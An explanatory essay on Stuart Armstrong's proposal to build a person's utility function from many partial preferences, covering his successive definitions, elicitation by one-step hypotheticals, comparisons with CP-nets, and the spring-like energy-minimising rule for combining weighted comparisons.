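# Can human preferences be captured fully by partial preferences over pairs of outcomes?

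## What a partial preference is and what the question asks

A partial preference is a comparison that a person makes between two situations which differ in one respect, while everything else stays the same. "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)" expresses one. So does "I don't want to go down that alley, lest I get mugged." Both examples come from Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In a research agenda of 2019 he proposed to take a very large number of such comparisons and build from them a single account of everything a person wants. His purpose was practical. An artificial intelligence that acts for someone needs to know what that person prefers, including in situations the person has never thought about, and Armstrong hoped that many small judgements could supply the answer. (Developers already use human preferences as the data for training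 language models, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.)

Most partial preferences are ordinary. *Simple and composite partial preferences*, a short post that accompanies the agenda, lists "this painting is better than that one", "I don't like getting punched" and "that was embarrassing". In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong described someone who is going to the cinema and would like to bring a friend. The person's mental model contains the film, the person, and the friend, who either comes or doesn't. Almost everything else in the universe could be different without changing the judgement.

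Armstrong would elicit such judgements with one-step hypotheticals, which are short imagined cases that call up a preference while disturbing the person as little as possible. Some short cases still set off a long train of thought. An example is whether ten firefighters should have gone into Notre-Dame during the fire to save a supposed piece of the True Cross, given a 10% chance that all of them would die. Most people will go back and forth on that. Armstrong wants each building block to be a single clear verdict, so he would count the result as a composite of several partial preferences.

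### The vocabulary of ranking

An *outcome*, or world, is a complete description of how things go, including history, because people care about the past. For example, someone who thinks that one shouldn't speak ill of the dead cares about who has died as well as what people are saying now. A *preference* ranks one outcome above another. Our cinema-goer, for instance, prefers the world where the friend is in the next seat to the world where that seat is empty.

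"Better" and "equally good" can both be defined from the weaker relation "at least as good as". A is better than B if A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A. A and B are equally good if each is at least as good as the other.

The relation is *transitive* if, whenever it holds from A to B and from B to C, it also holds from A to C. For example, someone who ranks tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as cocoa, also ranks tea at least as high as cocoa. The relation is *complete* if it holds in at least one direction for every pair, as it does for a diner who can rank any two dishes on the menu, ties allowed. A relation with both properties is a complete ranking.

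*Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, another of Armstrong's posts, defines a *preorder* as a relation that is transitive and reflexive (every outcome is at least as good as itself). A preorder need not be complete. For example, "at least as good at both maths and French" is a preorder on the pupils in a class, but it doesn't rank two pupils if one is better at maths and the other at French.

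That pair of pupils is a *gap*, meaning that neither ranks above the other and they aren't equal either. A gap is easy to mistake for a tie. Suppose someone prefers neither a career in law nor a career in music, and still prefers neither after the law firm adds a hundred pounds to its offer. If the two careers had been exactly equally good, the extra hundred pounds would have made law the preferred choice.

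A *cycle* is a chain of comparisons that ends where it began. Armstrong's example in the interview is a diner who would swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie, and perhaps maple pie for the mousse.

Finally, a *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes, such as 3 for maple pie, 2 for cherry pie and 1 for the mousse. It is ordinal if only the order of the numbers matters and cardinal if the differences between them matter too. Any two numbers can be compared, so a utility function always yields a complete ranking. If a person's preferences have gaps but no cycles, one can still find numbers that respect every comparison the person made, but those numbers will also rank the pairs the person left open. A complete ranking that keeps all the comparisons in an incomplete one is called a *completion* of it. If there is a cycle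 of strict preferences, no numbers can respect every comparison, because the mousse would need both a lower and a higher number than the maple pie. Whoever builds the utility function must then overrule at least one of the person's comparisons.

### Two senses of "partial"

In the interview, Armstrong said these preferences are "partial" because they cover only some of what the person cares about and because the mental models behind them cover only a small part of the world. This differs from the mathematical term "partial order", where "partial" means that the relation can leave some pairs unranked.

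Neither property implies the other. A miser who ranks worlds only by his own bank balance considers a single feature but ranks every pair of worlds. Someone choosing between two careers might consider every feature of both and still have no ranking between them.

Still, a partial preference in Armstrong's sense leaves some pairs of worlds unranked, because it compares only worlds that share a background. *Partial preferences and models* gives the example of someone deciding whether to walk or run home. The GDP of Sweden, the distance from Earth to the Voyager 2 probe and the number of deaths from malaria play no part in the decision. These are *background variables*, features of the world that the comparison holds fixed.

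Suppose this person would rather run home than walk, and Sweden's economy can either grow or shrink. That makes four worlds and six pairs of worlds. The preference for running ranks two of the pairs, since running beats walking if the economy grows and also if it shrinks. It doesn't rank the other four, such as the pair of running home while the economy shrinks and walking home while it grows. Real backgrounds have far more than two settings, and the share of ranked pairs falls quickly as the number of settings rises. With a hundred settings there are 200 worlds and 19,900 pairs, and the preference for running ranks only 100 of those pairs, or about half of one per cent.

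Swedish prosperity is irrelevant only to the decision at hand, and only within a normal range. As the post points out, if Sweden's GDP dropped to zero overnight, the news might well affect how fast someone goes home. So it would be a mistake to fill in the missing pairs by assuming the person doesn't care about Sweden at all. On that assumption, running would beat walking however Sweden was doing, and the four worlds could be completely ranked.

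An unranked pair here may just be one that this comparison gives no information about, not a gap in the person's values. A second partial preference, that it is better for Sweden to grow than to shrink, with the manner of getting home held fixed, ranks two more pairs. By transitivity, running while Sweden grows must then be better than walking while Sweden shrinks, which ranks a fifth pair. The remaining pair is running while Sweden shrinks and walking while it grows. Ranking it requires knowing how much the run matters compared with Sweden's growth. Armstrong therefore attaches a *weight* to each partial preference, its strength relative to the others, and combines the weighted preferences by a procedure he calls synthesis.

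### Why Armstrong looks inside mental models

Because of a theorem, Armstrong does not rely on watching what people choose to find out what they prefer, though this seems easier. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes behaviour and infers the goal behind it. The inference is manageable if the person always chooses well. People don't, so the program has to work out what the person wants and, at the same time, how the person gets from wanting to acting. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017; presented at NeurIPS in 2018) calls the first of these the reward function and the second the planner. A planner takes a reward function as input and returns a policy, a rule that fixes what the person does in every situation. An explanation of someone's behaviour is then a pair of a planner and a reward function that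 together yield the policy the person follows.

But too many pairs do so. A reader commenting on Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gave the example of a man who goes into his kitchen, picks up a knife, and makes a sandwich rather than stabbing himself. Here are three explanations.

- He wants the sandwich, and his planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- He wants to be stabbed, and his planner picks the action with the lowest reward.
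- He wants nothing, and his planner has him make sandwiches regardless.

All three predict the sandwich. Further observation won't distinguish between them, because one can construct each pair to match the man's whole policy, which covers what he would do in every situation. Any reward function can be made to fit his behavior by pairing it with a planner that ignores the reward function and returns the man's actual policy.

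Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and reward together. The second explanation is the first with a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner. Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so a sensible account of what someone wants and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

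Some silly explanations do better still. Any pair contains the policy, since applying the planner to the reward produces it, and so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But "he is perfectly rational, and at every moment he wants to do precisely what he is doing" takes only a few more lines once the policy is written down. It is therefore close to the simplest explanation there could be. A sensible explanation would have to record all the ways in which people go wrong, down to why an irrelevant number sways what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann think that this makes it more complex than the silly ones. They offer this last claim only as a conjecture, with qualitative arguments behind it. The point about minus signs is a proof, though it does assume a reasonable programming language. (One could always design a perverse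 language in which the sensible explanation is written "0".)

The reader with the sandwich objected that one look at the man in the kitchen is enough to rule out the reward function on which he wants to be stabbed, and that a few more obvious tests would rule out most of the other harmful ones. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but that a vast number would remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and that excluding them all is in effect writing the right one in by hand. They did not agree on how much one has to assume, but both accepted that one has to assume something beyond the behaviour, and only that point matters here.

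Armstrong assumes that preferences exist in mental models. At a given moment, a person prefers whichever option they represent to themselves as better. In the interview, he supported this partly with the example of lying. People misstate their preferences in court, in politics and at dinner, and doing so knowingly means knowing that their words don't match the model in their head.

Looking inside the head doesn't by itself escape the theorem. In his post on assigning values to humans, Armstrong counts complete knowledge of a person's brain wiring among the observations, and the ambiguity remains as long as the wiring is used only to predict behaviour. Armstrong resolves the ambiguity by deciding to count certain inner states as preferences. He calls this a normative assumption, which he has chosen and which no fact about brains compels. Under this assumption, two people who behave identically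 in every possible situation could have different preferences if their inner models differ. Someone who thinks that a person's real preferences are the ones they would hold after long reflection will object that Armstrong starts from the wrong material, however well he combines it.

### Three questions in one

Even if we grant the assumption, the question of whether partial preferences over pairs can capture what people prefer combines three separate questions, and answering one doesn't settle the others.

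One question is whether pairs provide enough data. "This painting is better than that one" compares two things, but "That was embarrassing" becomes a comparison only when somebody supplies an alternative, presumably a world in which it never happened. Armstrong allows comparisons among three or four situations, on the grounds that they can be rebuilt from pairs. A harder question is what information must accompany each pair. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes partial preferences as simple statements that A is better than B, each tied to the model the person was using at the time. If the preference depends heavily on that model, a list of which outcomes were preferred to which leaves out important information.

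Another question is whether the pairs determine the rest of the ranking. In the example of the walker and the Swedes, settling the last of six pairs took a weight, and that was an easy case because the person had a view about each feature separately. Sometimes people have no view to start from. In the interview, Armstrong imagines an elected leader who begins to behave like an autocrat. Citizens know that they should resist tyranny and put up with disappointing elections, and the new situation has features of both. He says that these citizens have no partial preference yet, and that the one they form may depend on, for example, the order in which they hear the facts. He had called human values contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and he thought the first three problems were relatively easy to deal with but the last was not. If two reasonable procedures can produce different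 rankings from the same comparisons, then the ranking depends partly on the procedure.

The remaining question is whether partial preferences can also capture values about oneself. Wanting GDP to rise is a preference about the world, while wanting to be someone who believes only what is true is an *identity preference*, which is about who one is or what one does. Armstrong treats the two kinds differently when he combines them, and he concedes that preferences may not fully capture what people mean by their identity.

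There are roughly three views on these questions. Armstrong holds that partial preferences are enough if they are combined carefully, since he thinks a sufficiently complicated utility function can capture as much of what people value as anyone wants. Others hold that some outcomes cannot be ranked against each other, so a utility function imposes a ranking where none exists. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes this objection, criticizing utility functions for neglecting the possible incommensurability of human values. The same paper also supports the third view, that a preference leaves out part of what people value even when the ranking is clear, because a preference records that someone chose honesty over comfort but not what honesty means to them.

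## Armstrong's successive definitions of a partial preference

Armstrong gave three definitions of a partial preference in 2019, in March, July and September. Each time he was trying to capture the same ordinary thought, that one thing is better than another if nothing else changes. He gave up the March definition because it was too narrow and the July definition because it was too broad.

### March: two values and a background

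*Partial preferences and models* divides the features of a world into a foreground, Y, which is whatever the person is thinking about, and a background, Z, which is the rest. A foreground value y and a background value z together make a world (y, z). A partial preference is a choice of two foreground values, y+ and y−, with the judgement that

(y+, z) is better than (y−, z), for every z in Z.

In one of Armstrong's examples, someone prefers a chocolate ice cream to a kick in the groin. The ice cream is y+, the kick is y−, and z is everything else, including the weather and the government. Each z gives two worlds that differ only in whether the person gets the ice cream or the kick, and the preference ranks those two worlds.

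The foreground can hold several things or only one. For someone deciding whether to run home, it might include their tiredness, their future health and how they will look to passers-by, or it might include only the monster behind them. A reader asked how this differed from a causal network in which the foreground variables cause the decision and the others don't. Armstrong replied that the two are very similar as long as the background stays within its ordinary range.

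The March definition cannot capture the thought "the more people smile, the better the world is" as a single preference. For any given background, it compares only two worlds, so it cannot rank three people smiling above two and two above one. One could write down a separate preference for every number of smiles, but the person has only one thought in mind. Armstrong considered this a major flaw.

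A reader found a different fault in the definition. Armstrong had included a technical condition that the foreground and background fit together smoothly, so that small changes in y and z reach every nearby world. The reader imagined that the possible worlds form two Möbius bands (each a strip given a half twist and joined end to end), with every world on one band better than every world on the other. If the background is a circle drawn along the middle of each band, each point on the good circle is better than the matching point on the bad one, so there ought to be a partial preference. But a foreground and a circular background that fit together smoothly form an untwisted loop, and the strip around the middle of a Möbius band is always twisted, so the definition excludes this case.

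The reader admitted the example was artificial, but thought that work on AI safety should hold up even if our understanding of physics is wrong. Armstrong answered that he had already dropped the definition because of other problems. The objection applies only to the smoothness condition, which neither later definition includes.

### July: any preorder

In *Toy model piece #1*, a partial preference is any preorder on the set of worlds. Let w(n, v) be a world in which n people are smiling and v covers everything else, and read ≤ as "at most as good as". The thought about smiles is then

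w(n, v) ≤ w(m, v′) exactly when n ≤ m and v = v′.

This ranks worlds with one, two and three smiles in a single order, provided nothing else changes, and leaves worlds with different backgrounds unranked. Every preference that fits the March definition also fits this one.

Unfortunately, almost anything fits the preorder definition. A complete ranking of all possible worlds is a preorder, so a person's entire values, fully worked out, would count as a single partial preference. Preorders also don't distinguish foreground from background. Armstrong told the reader who had brought up Möbius bands that preorders could express everything he wanted but were much less intuitive as a model of how people think.

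Armstrong expected sensible partial preferences to look like the one about smiles, where the worlds fall into separate chains, one for each background. Each chain is completely ordered, and worlds in different chains aren't ranked against each other. A reader pointed out that preorders need not split up like this. Someone might think that world 3 is better than both world 1 and world 2, but have no view on how worlds 1 and 2 compare. The three worlds are then connected but don't form a chain. Armstrong agreed, and said he was taking the sensible cases first and the general case afterwards.

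The reader objected to the word "sensible". Suppose someone thinks that more social connection is better once everyone has food, water and shelter, and also that, in extreme poverty, it is better to live in a country with a good safety net. These preferences concern different worlds, so they produce different chains, and neither chain places the comfortable worlds above the destitute ones. Armstrong replied that each partial preference is only a piece of the total, and he added a third preference, that extreme poverty is worse than having one's needs met. This works here because nearly everybody has that third preference, but it would not help with two chains that the person has never compared.

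Preorders also turn circular preferences into ties. Armstrong's example is the opinion that Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast, so that Sydney is nicer than Brisbane, Perth is nicer than Sydney, and Brisbane is nicer than Perth. In a preorder, "at least as good as" is transitive. Brisbane is at least as good as Perth, and Perth is at least as good as Sydney, so Brisbane must be at least as good as Sydney. But Sydney is also at least as good as Brisbane, so the two are equally good. The same argument applies to the other cities, so they are all tied in the preorder, even though the person thought each was nicer than the one before.

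### September: a map from better worlds to worse ones

The definition in *Toy model piece #4* lies between the other two. Let W be the set of all worlds, which Armstrong takes to be finite, and let X be some of those worlds. Let l be a one-to-one map from X into W, meaning that it never takes two different worlds to the same place. The preference is that

x is better than l(x), for every x in X.

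One can think of l as making a world worse in one particular way. In the ice cream example, l replaces the ice cream with the kick. Every world in X contains an ice cream and none of the worlds that l produces do, so the two sets don't overlap, and the result is the March definition again.

The sets can also overlap, and this is what allows for series. Take the preference "n+1 people is better than n", where l removes one person. Start with a village of three people, and call that world v3. Applying l gives v2, applying it again gives v1, and once more gives the empty village, v0. So

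v3 is better than v2, v2 is better than v1, and v1 is better than v0.

The chain stops at v0, which is not in X because there is nobody left to remove. In the other direction, it stops when the background can't hold any more people. Armstrong guesses that this limit is thousands for an idyllic village, trillions for a human population confined to Earth, and far more for a civilisation spread across the stars. Under the March definition, every foreground value has to combine with every background, which requires making sense of an idyllic village of 10²⁰ people. Using l avoids this because the chains can have different lengths.

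Worlds linked by l can form only chains and cycles. A world has at most one world directly below it, because l takes it to only one place, and at most one directly above it, because l is one-to-one. If you follow l downwards from any world, you either reach a world outside X or return to where you started. The Australian opinion forms a cycle, because l replaces life in Sydney with life in Brisbane, Brisbane with Perth, and Perth with Sydney. Each step is a strict preference, so the definition keeps the cycle, and Armstrong removes it only later, by giving all its members the same number.

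One reader asked why Armstrong didn't simply define a partial preference as a preorder made of separate chains and cycles. Armstrong replied that the map felt more intuitive and closer to what people seem to have in their heads.

Another reader couldn't see how to express "I prefer apples to both bananas and peaches". The map can take a world with an apple to the same world with a banana or with a peach, but not to both. The July definition can handle this. The reader then suggested that the sentence contains two preferences, apples over bananas and apples over peaches, each with its own map. This works, but it fits awkwardly with the reason for dropping the March definition, because "more smiles are better" can also be split into pieces. Perhaps the only difference is that splitting the smiles preference takes a great many pieces instead of two.

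The population example also has to be split into several maps if it matters who the people are. Suppose there are four possible villagers and everything else is fixed. Then there are six possible worlds with two villagers but only four with one, so no one-to-one map can take every two-person world to a one-person world. One could instead use several one-to-one maps, such as one that removes Ann from every world she lives in and another that does the same for Bob. But together these represent the view that it is better if Ann exists and better if Bob exists, which is not quite the view that more people are better. Armstrong's worlds are complete descriptions, including who is in them, so his own example doesn't fit into a single map as easily as it seems to.

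Armstrong would also split a comparison among several situations into pairs. Someone might say that they'd like to watch superhero films with Alan, that Beth would be acceptable, and that they don't want to go with Carol. This splits into Alan over Beth and Beth over Carol, and Alan over Carol follows by transitivity. A ranking of n situations needs only n−1 such pairs, so Armstrong allows longer comparisons as a practical convenience that makes no difference to the theory.

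Armstrong is right about the order. But "will do" and "definitely not" also suggest that the drop from Beth to Carol is bigger than the drop from Alan to Beth, and the pairs preserve this only if each has a weight. The claim also assumes that the person compares Alan with Beth the same way whether or not Carol is a possibility.

Armstrong seems not to have revised the definition again. His April 2021 post *A possible preference algorithm* still links to the September version. By 2022, when he was interviewed on the AXRP podcast (*18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*), he was working on how an AI should extend a concept, such as "mass" or "this picture contains a hot dog", to situations unlike those in which it learned it. This problem resembles the earlier difficulty about backgrounds, since a partial preference also relies on concepts that may stop being well defined when the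 world changes enough.

### Finding the comparisons

We can define the form of a comparison without knowing which comparisons a person would make. People have very few preferences in mind at any moment. Someone absorbed in writing an explanation isn't thinking about politics or music, though they could give an opinion on either if a friend asked.

Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals are meant to reach these background opinions. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, a hypothetical is any short event that would lead a person to picture a situation and judge it. It could be a question from a friend, an email, or something on a television in the background. The person has to think about the situation but doesn't have to answer. Armstrong imagines all such events that could happen over, say, a week, and treats each one as if it came first, so that no earlier question has affected the reaction.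 Nobody could run all these tests on a real person, so the AI would have to estimate the results.

The situations can be new to the person. For example, Armstrong asks whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living tribe of them. The description has to be short, because a long one could sway the person's answer. He wants to know what people would think on first meeting a problem, rather than what they would think if they were wiser.

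Even first reactions vary, as Armstrong (2019) illustrates in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, where he imagines asking someone how much they would pay for a small violin. In his invented data, the answers vary widely and average about 5.5. They differ between morning, midday and evening, and they differ again if the question includes the (accurate) word "handmade". One could take the average, or give more weight to the evening answers because there are fewer of them. One could also ask whether this person really cares about handmade things or just reacts warmly to the word. Armstrong thinks the choice should depend largely on the person's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about which preferences to have or how much they should count.

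Armstrong says that in practice one could ask one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed and spoiled any further data. A reader wondered whether the earlier data was the spoiled part, since we usually trust an opinion more after someone has thought about it for longer. They disagree about what to measure. Armstrong wants to measure the person's attitude as it is now, and is willing to accept some hasty answers.

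Another reader asked whether the hypotheticals reveal existing preferences or force people to make up new ones and then stick to them. Armstrong said they did a bit of both. He expected the answers to contradict each other more often than answers to everyday questions do, but not to be random, and he thought the pattern of contradictions would be informative. He was less worried about people rationalising their first answer, because most of the questions are never asked.

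*Toy model 6 rationality and partial preferences* considers hypotheticals extended into conversations, with more arguments and evidence. If someone usually reaches the same conclusion after hearing most of the relevant points, that conclusion is a good candidate for their real view. If their answer depends on the order of the evidence or on how long they had to think, the preference is probably weak.

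A third reader doubted that preferences have a fixed direction. Someone might prefer an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow. Armstrong classed this as a conditional preference, and his notion of a world allows for it, since eating an apple after a week of apples is a different outcome from eating one after a week of oranges. The reader accepted this but still worried that, if it is so easy to overlook a condition on a preference about fruit, a system built on such descriptions could be missing other conditions that matter more.

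### Simple and composite preferences

Armstrong's notes on whether to send firefighters into Notre-Dame to save a relic show the thinking that can happen between a question and its answer. He was sure the relic wasn't genuine, but he values important medieval objects like it. On the other hand, he doesn't much miss historical objects lost long ago. Millions would appreciate this one in future, and he gives some weight to the feelings of religious people and of the French. He counted a 10% chance of ten deaths as about as bad as one certain death. Firefighters accept such risks as part of the job, so he didn't give them the extra weight he would give to innocent bystanders, but they are probably young and have many years of life to lose. Visitors would still enjoy the cathedral without the relic. He decided against sending them in, and added that a lower risk or a more treasured object would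 change his mind.

Most of these steps express a partial preference, which is why he calls the verdict a composite. Some express meta-preferences, such as his decision to be wary of favouring whatever already exists. The reasoning that connects the steps is also a meta-preference, because it determines what he considers and what he ignores.

Another person could answer the same question with a simple preference. They might hold that no object is worth a human life, or that something millions have worshipped is worth far more than ten lives. In either case they form one mental model and make one comparison. So whether a preference is simple or composite depends on how the person thinks about the question.

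A map that takes each world in which the firefighters stay outside to the matching world in which they go in would satisfy the September definition, however much deliberation lay behind it. The requirement of a single mental model is therefore an extra psychological condition that the mathematics doesn't enforce. This condition matters when preferences are combined. If Armstrong included his verdict on the relic alongside his views about old objects and young firefighters, the same considerations would count twice.

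### CP-nets, an older notation

When Armstrong published the March definition, he suspected that someone had already developed the idea and asked readers what to search for. One of them later pointed him to conditional preference networks, or CP-nets. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) describe these in *CP-nets*, which first appeared in 2004. They were interested in software that helps people choose products or arranges documents to suit them, and they wanted users to be able to state preferences naturally, without giving numbers.

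Armstrong's definitions begin from an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one. He meant that a round table would be better if the height, wood, price and so on were much the same, not that any round table would beat any square one. Philosophers call this a *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") preference, and Armstrong's partial preferences are of this kind.

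To build a CP-net, one lists the variables that matter and asks, for each, which other variables affect the person's preference about it. These are its parents. The person then ranks the values of the variable once for every combination of the parents' values. In one example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup whatever the wine. The preference about wine has soup as its parent: white with fish soup, and red with vegetable soup. These statements rank all four dinners:

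1. fish soup with white wine
2. fish soup with red wine
3. vegetable soup with red wine
4. vegetable soup with white wine

The rule for wine with fish orders the top two dinners, and the rule for wine with vegetables orders the bottom two. The second dinner ranks above the third because both have red wine and the diner prefers fish soup. Boutilier and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that this ranking also makes the wrong soup worse than the wrong wine, although the diner never said so. A parent variable automatically takes priority over the variables that depend on it. Most CP-nets leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, and many leave a large number.

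The dinner example is easy to put in Armstrong's terms. One map replaces fish soup with vegetable soup and keeps the wine. Another replaces the right wine for the soup with the wrong one. Both maps are one-to-one and consist of chains of two worlds. Armstrong noticed the resemblance himself when discussing his population example.

"All else equal" can be stronger than it sounds. Suppose the diner doesn't mind which soup comes but still wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. In a CP-net, not minding means that swapping the soup makes no difference if the wine stays the same. Fish with white is then better than fish with red, which is as good as vegetable with red. Vegetable with red is better than vegetable with white, which is as good as fish with white, so fish with white is better than itself. Boutilier and colleagues conclude that someone with these preferences about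 wine can't be indifferent about soup, other things being equal. The diner presumably meant that either soup is fine as long as the wine matches it, which is a claim about the two together.

CP-nets also differ from Armstrong's approach. Someone who builds a CP-net fixes the variables in advance and treats every combination of their values as an outcome, so the idyllic village with 10²⁰ inhabitants would again count as one. The user of a CP-net states preferences openly, whereas Armstrong wants to find them in mental models that the person may never have put into words. As the reader who recommended CP-nets noted, a CP-net also orders outcomes without assigning them numbers, but Armstrong needs a utility function at the end.

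## Turning many comparisons into one utility function

Armstrong wants to end up with a utility function, even though he thinks human preferences are very far from being one. His first reason is that utility functions tend to be stable; he says he isn't motivated by admiration for them or by mathematical elegance. An AI that maximises a utility function and can rewrite its own goals will judge each possible rewrite by its current function. Most rewrites will look bad, because an AI with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. Circular preferences provide no such fixed standard. Armstrong also expects human preferences to settle into a fixed form before long, and he would rather build a stable synthesis deliberately than start with an unstable one and let it change until it happens to become stable.

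His other reason is that a utility function transfers easily from one agent or situation to another. A cook's habits may be useless in someone else's kitchen, but a different cook can still use the first cook's ranking of dishes to decide what to make.

One reader of the agenda agreed that there must be some formal way of combining preferences, but doubted that the result should be a utility function. Suppose engineers want a robot that accepts correction, and they have a test that scores ways of making decisions, whereas a utility function scores worlds. To use the test, they would have to translate worlds into ways of making decisions and then the scores into utilities, and they could make errors at each step.

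Armstrong aims for an adequate utility function rather than an elegant one, which could be dangerous if its elegance came from leaving out things people really want. The construction involves many arbitrary choices, and he hopes that any sensible set of them will avoid disasters. For example, someone's views about autonomy, pain and personal growth might, if extended badly, add up to a preference for killing everyone. But the construction also includes that person's strong preference against killing everyone.

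Armstrong makes a similar argument about approximations. He considers an AI that might end all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Since we can see that most people's preferences wouldn't favour total loneliness, he argues, a very intelligent AI should see it too. A reader objected that one procedure works out the utility function and a separate AI uses it, so the AI's intelligence is no evidence that the procedure is good. Armstrong replied that he was only defending the approximation. If the ideal synthesis is a good definition of what someone wants, a clever AI can get close enough to it to avoid disasters that people would recognise. His argument gives no reason to think that the ideal synthesis is a good definition.

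Contradictions worry him less, because he thinks two preferences are very rarely so opposed that no compromise exists, and that a weighted sum will find the compromise. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online games. Suppose charity work alone scores 10 for altruism and 0 for aggression, murder scores −100 and 10, and charity work plus gaming scores 9 and 7. The totals are 10, −90 and 16, so the combination wins, because there happens to be an option that scores well on both preferences. If the only options were charity and murder, charity would win and the aggressive preference would not be satisfied at all.

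### Why simple addition fails

Armstrong's first method turned each partial preference into a utility function over all worlds, giving a neutral score to any world the preference didn't mention, and then took the weighted sum of these functions. In *Toy model piece 5*, he gives an example in which this goes wrong.

Suppose someone is choosing between five flats and makes five comparisons, each with a weight of 1:

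- A is better than C.
- A is better than B.
- B is better than C.
- B is better than D.
- B is better than E.

Each comparison adds half a point to the better flat's score, takes half a point from the worse one's, and leaves the other scores unchanged. A wins twice and ends up with 1. B wins three times and loses once, so it also ends up with 1. The method ranks A and B as equally good, although the person said that A was better. If they also said that B was better than a sixth flat, F, B would move ahead of A. B scores well mainly because the person compared it with more flats.

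One could also ask the person to compare A with D and E. But they might compare A with D only by reasoning that A beats B and B beats D. That would be a composite preference, as described in *Simple and composite partial preferences*, and including it would count those two judgements twice.

A second fault is that addition gives extra weight to a comparison that already follows from the others. If the person had said only that A was better than B and B better than C, addition would put A one point above C. Including the comparison of A with C widens the gap to two points. Armstrong thinks it should often have the opposite effect. If A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, we would expect A to be better than C by 2. Someone who says that A is better than C by only 1 is giving a reason to move A and C closer together.

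### The energy-minimising rule

Armstrong's replacement works like a set of springs. The five flats are points on a vertical line, with a spring between each pair that the person compared. Each spring's natural length is the weight of the comparison. The spring pushes the points apart if they are closer than that and pulls them together if they are further apart. The utilities are the heights at which the springs have the least total energy.

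If someone prefers H to G with weight w, the energy of that comparison is

w × (w − (U(H) − U(G)))².

The rule chooses the utilities that minimize the sum of these terms. When a partial preference covers many pairs of worlds, as "the more people smile, the better" does, Armstrong first averages over its pairs so that a single thought about smiling doesn't count thousands of times.

The weight w appears twice in the formula because it sets both how far apart the two outcomes should be and how much it matters to get that distance right. Armstrong admits that one of these could be small while the other is large. For example, someone can be quite certain of a very slight preference for one brand of tea. But he thinks that the two generally go together in humans.

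In the example with the flats, all the weights are 1. Only differences between utilities matter, so we can set B to 0. D and E each appear in a single comparison, which the rule can satisfy exactly by setting both to −1. The remaining three comparisons contribute

(1 − A)² + (1 + C)² + (1 − A + C)².

This is smallest when 2 − 2A + C = 0 and 2 − A + 2C = 0, which gives A = 2/3 and C = −2/3. The two methods compare as follows.

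| Flat | Addition | Energy rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −2/3 |
| D | −1/2 | −1 |
| E | −1/2 | −1 |

A is now above B, as the person said. The distance from A to C is 4/3, between the 2 implied by the two smaller steps and the 1 the person stated directly. If the person adds that B is better than F, the rule sets F to −1 and the other values don't change.

But C now ranks above D, although nobody compared them and addition had ranked D above C. The spring connecting C to A pulled it up. Whether this is sensible depends on what a weight of 1 means. If the person feels that all five differences are equally large, that is some evidence that C is only slightly worse than B, and ranking C above D is a reasonable inference. If they said only which flat they preferred each time and someone filled in the 1s, the ranking of C over D comes from those 1s, and either ranking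 is compatible with what the person said. Later sections cover where the weights come from and when comparisons settle a ranking without them.

When the weights are meaningful, the energy rule can rank pairs that would otherwise stay unranked. For the person running home, the unranked pair was running while Sweden's economy shrinks and walking while it grows. The rule makes the difference in utility between these worlds equal to the weight on running minus the weight on Sweden's growth.

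Armstrong tries the rule on a larger case in *Full toy model for preference learning*. A robot sorts blue eggs, called bleggs, and red cubes, called rubes, into bins. It has some slightly inconsistent preferences about where a rube should go:

- The rube bin is better than the blegg bin, with weight 20.
- The rube bin is better than the floor, with weight 12.
- The floor is better than the blegg bin, with weight 12.

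The last two comparisons suggest that the bins should be 24 apart, but the first suggests 20. With the floor at 0, the energy rule gives 10.46 to a rube in the rube bin and −10.46 to one in the blegg bin, so the bins are 20.92 apart. If all three comparisons were equally important, a rube in the rube bin would get 10.67, so the first comparison's extra importance has little effect. The robot cares less about bleggs, with weights of 17, 9 and 9, and a blegg in the blegg bin is worth 8.60.

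Armstrong made up the robot and its weights because he couldn't find a suitable agent in the machine-learning literature. The example shows that one can do the calculation, but not whether anyone could get such weights from a person. He says that working through it made him suspect there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

### Cycles and HodgeRank

No utility function can match all three preferences of a diner who would swap mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie, and maple pie for mousse. Suppose each preference has a weight of 1. The diner wants each swap to raise utility by 1, but the three changes must add up to zero because the swaps begin and end with mousse. The best the rule can do is give all three desserts the same utility. Each comparison is then off by 1, leaving a total energy of 3.

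If the weights are unequal, the rule usually reverses the weakest comparison. Armstrong said only that the diner would "perhaps" swap maple pie for the mousse, so we might give that preference a weight of 1 and the others 2. With the mousse at 0, cherry pie then gets 0.75 and maple pie 1.5. The rule shrinks the two strong preferences and reverses the weak one.

Statisticians had already studied almost the same calculation. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) describes a way to rank things such as films from large amounts of incomplete data. The method is now called HodgeRank, as in *Evaluating Visual Properties via Robust HodgeRank* (2014). It starts with a number for each compared pair, representing how much one item beat the other. It then scores the items so that the differences between scores match those numbers as closely as possible,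 measured by weighted squared error. The main difference from Armstrong's rule is that HodgeRank separates the size of a preference from its importance, which might be measured by the number of people who compared the pair.

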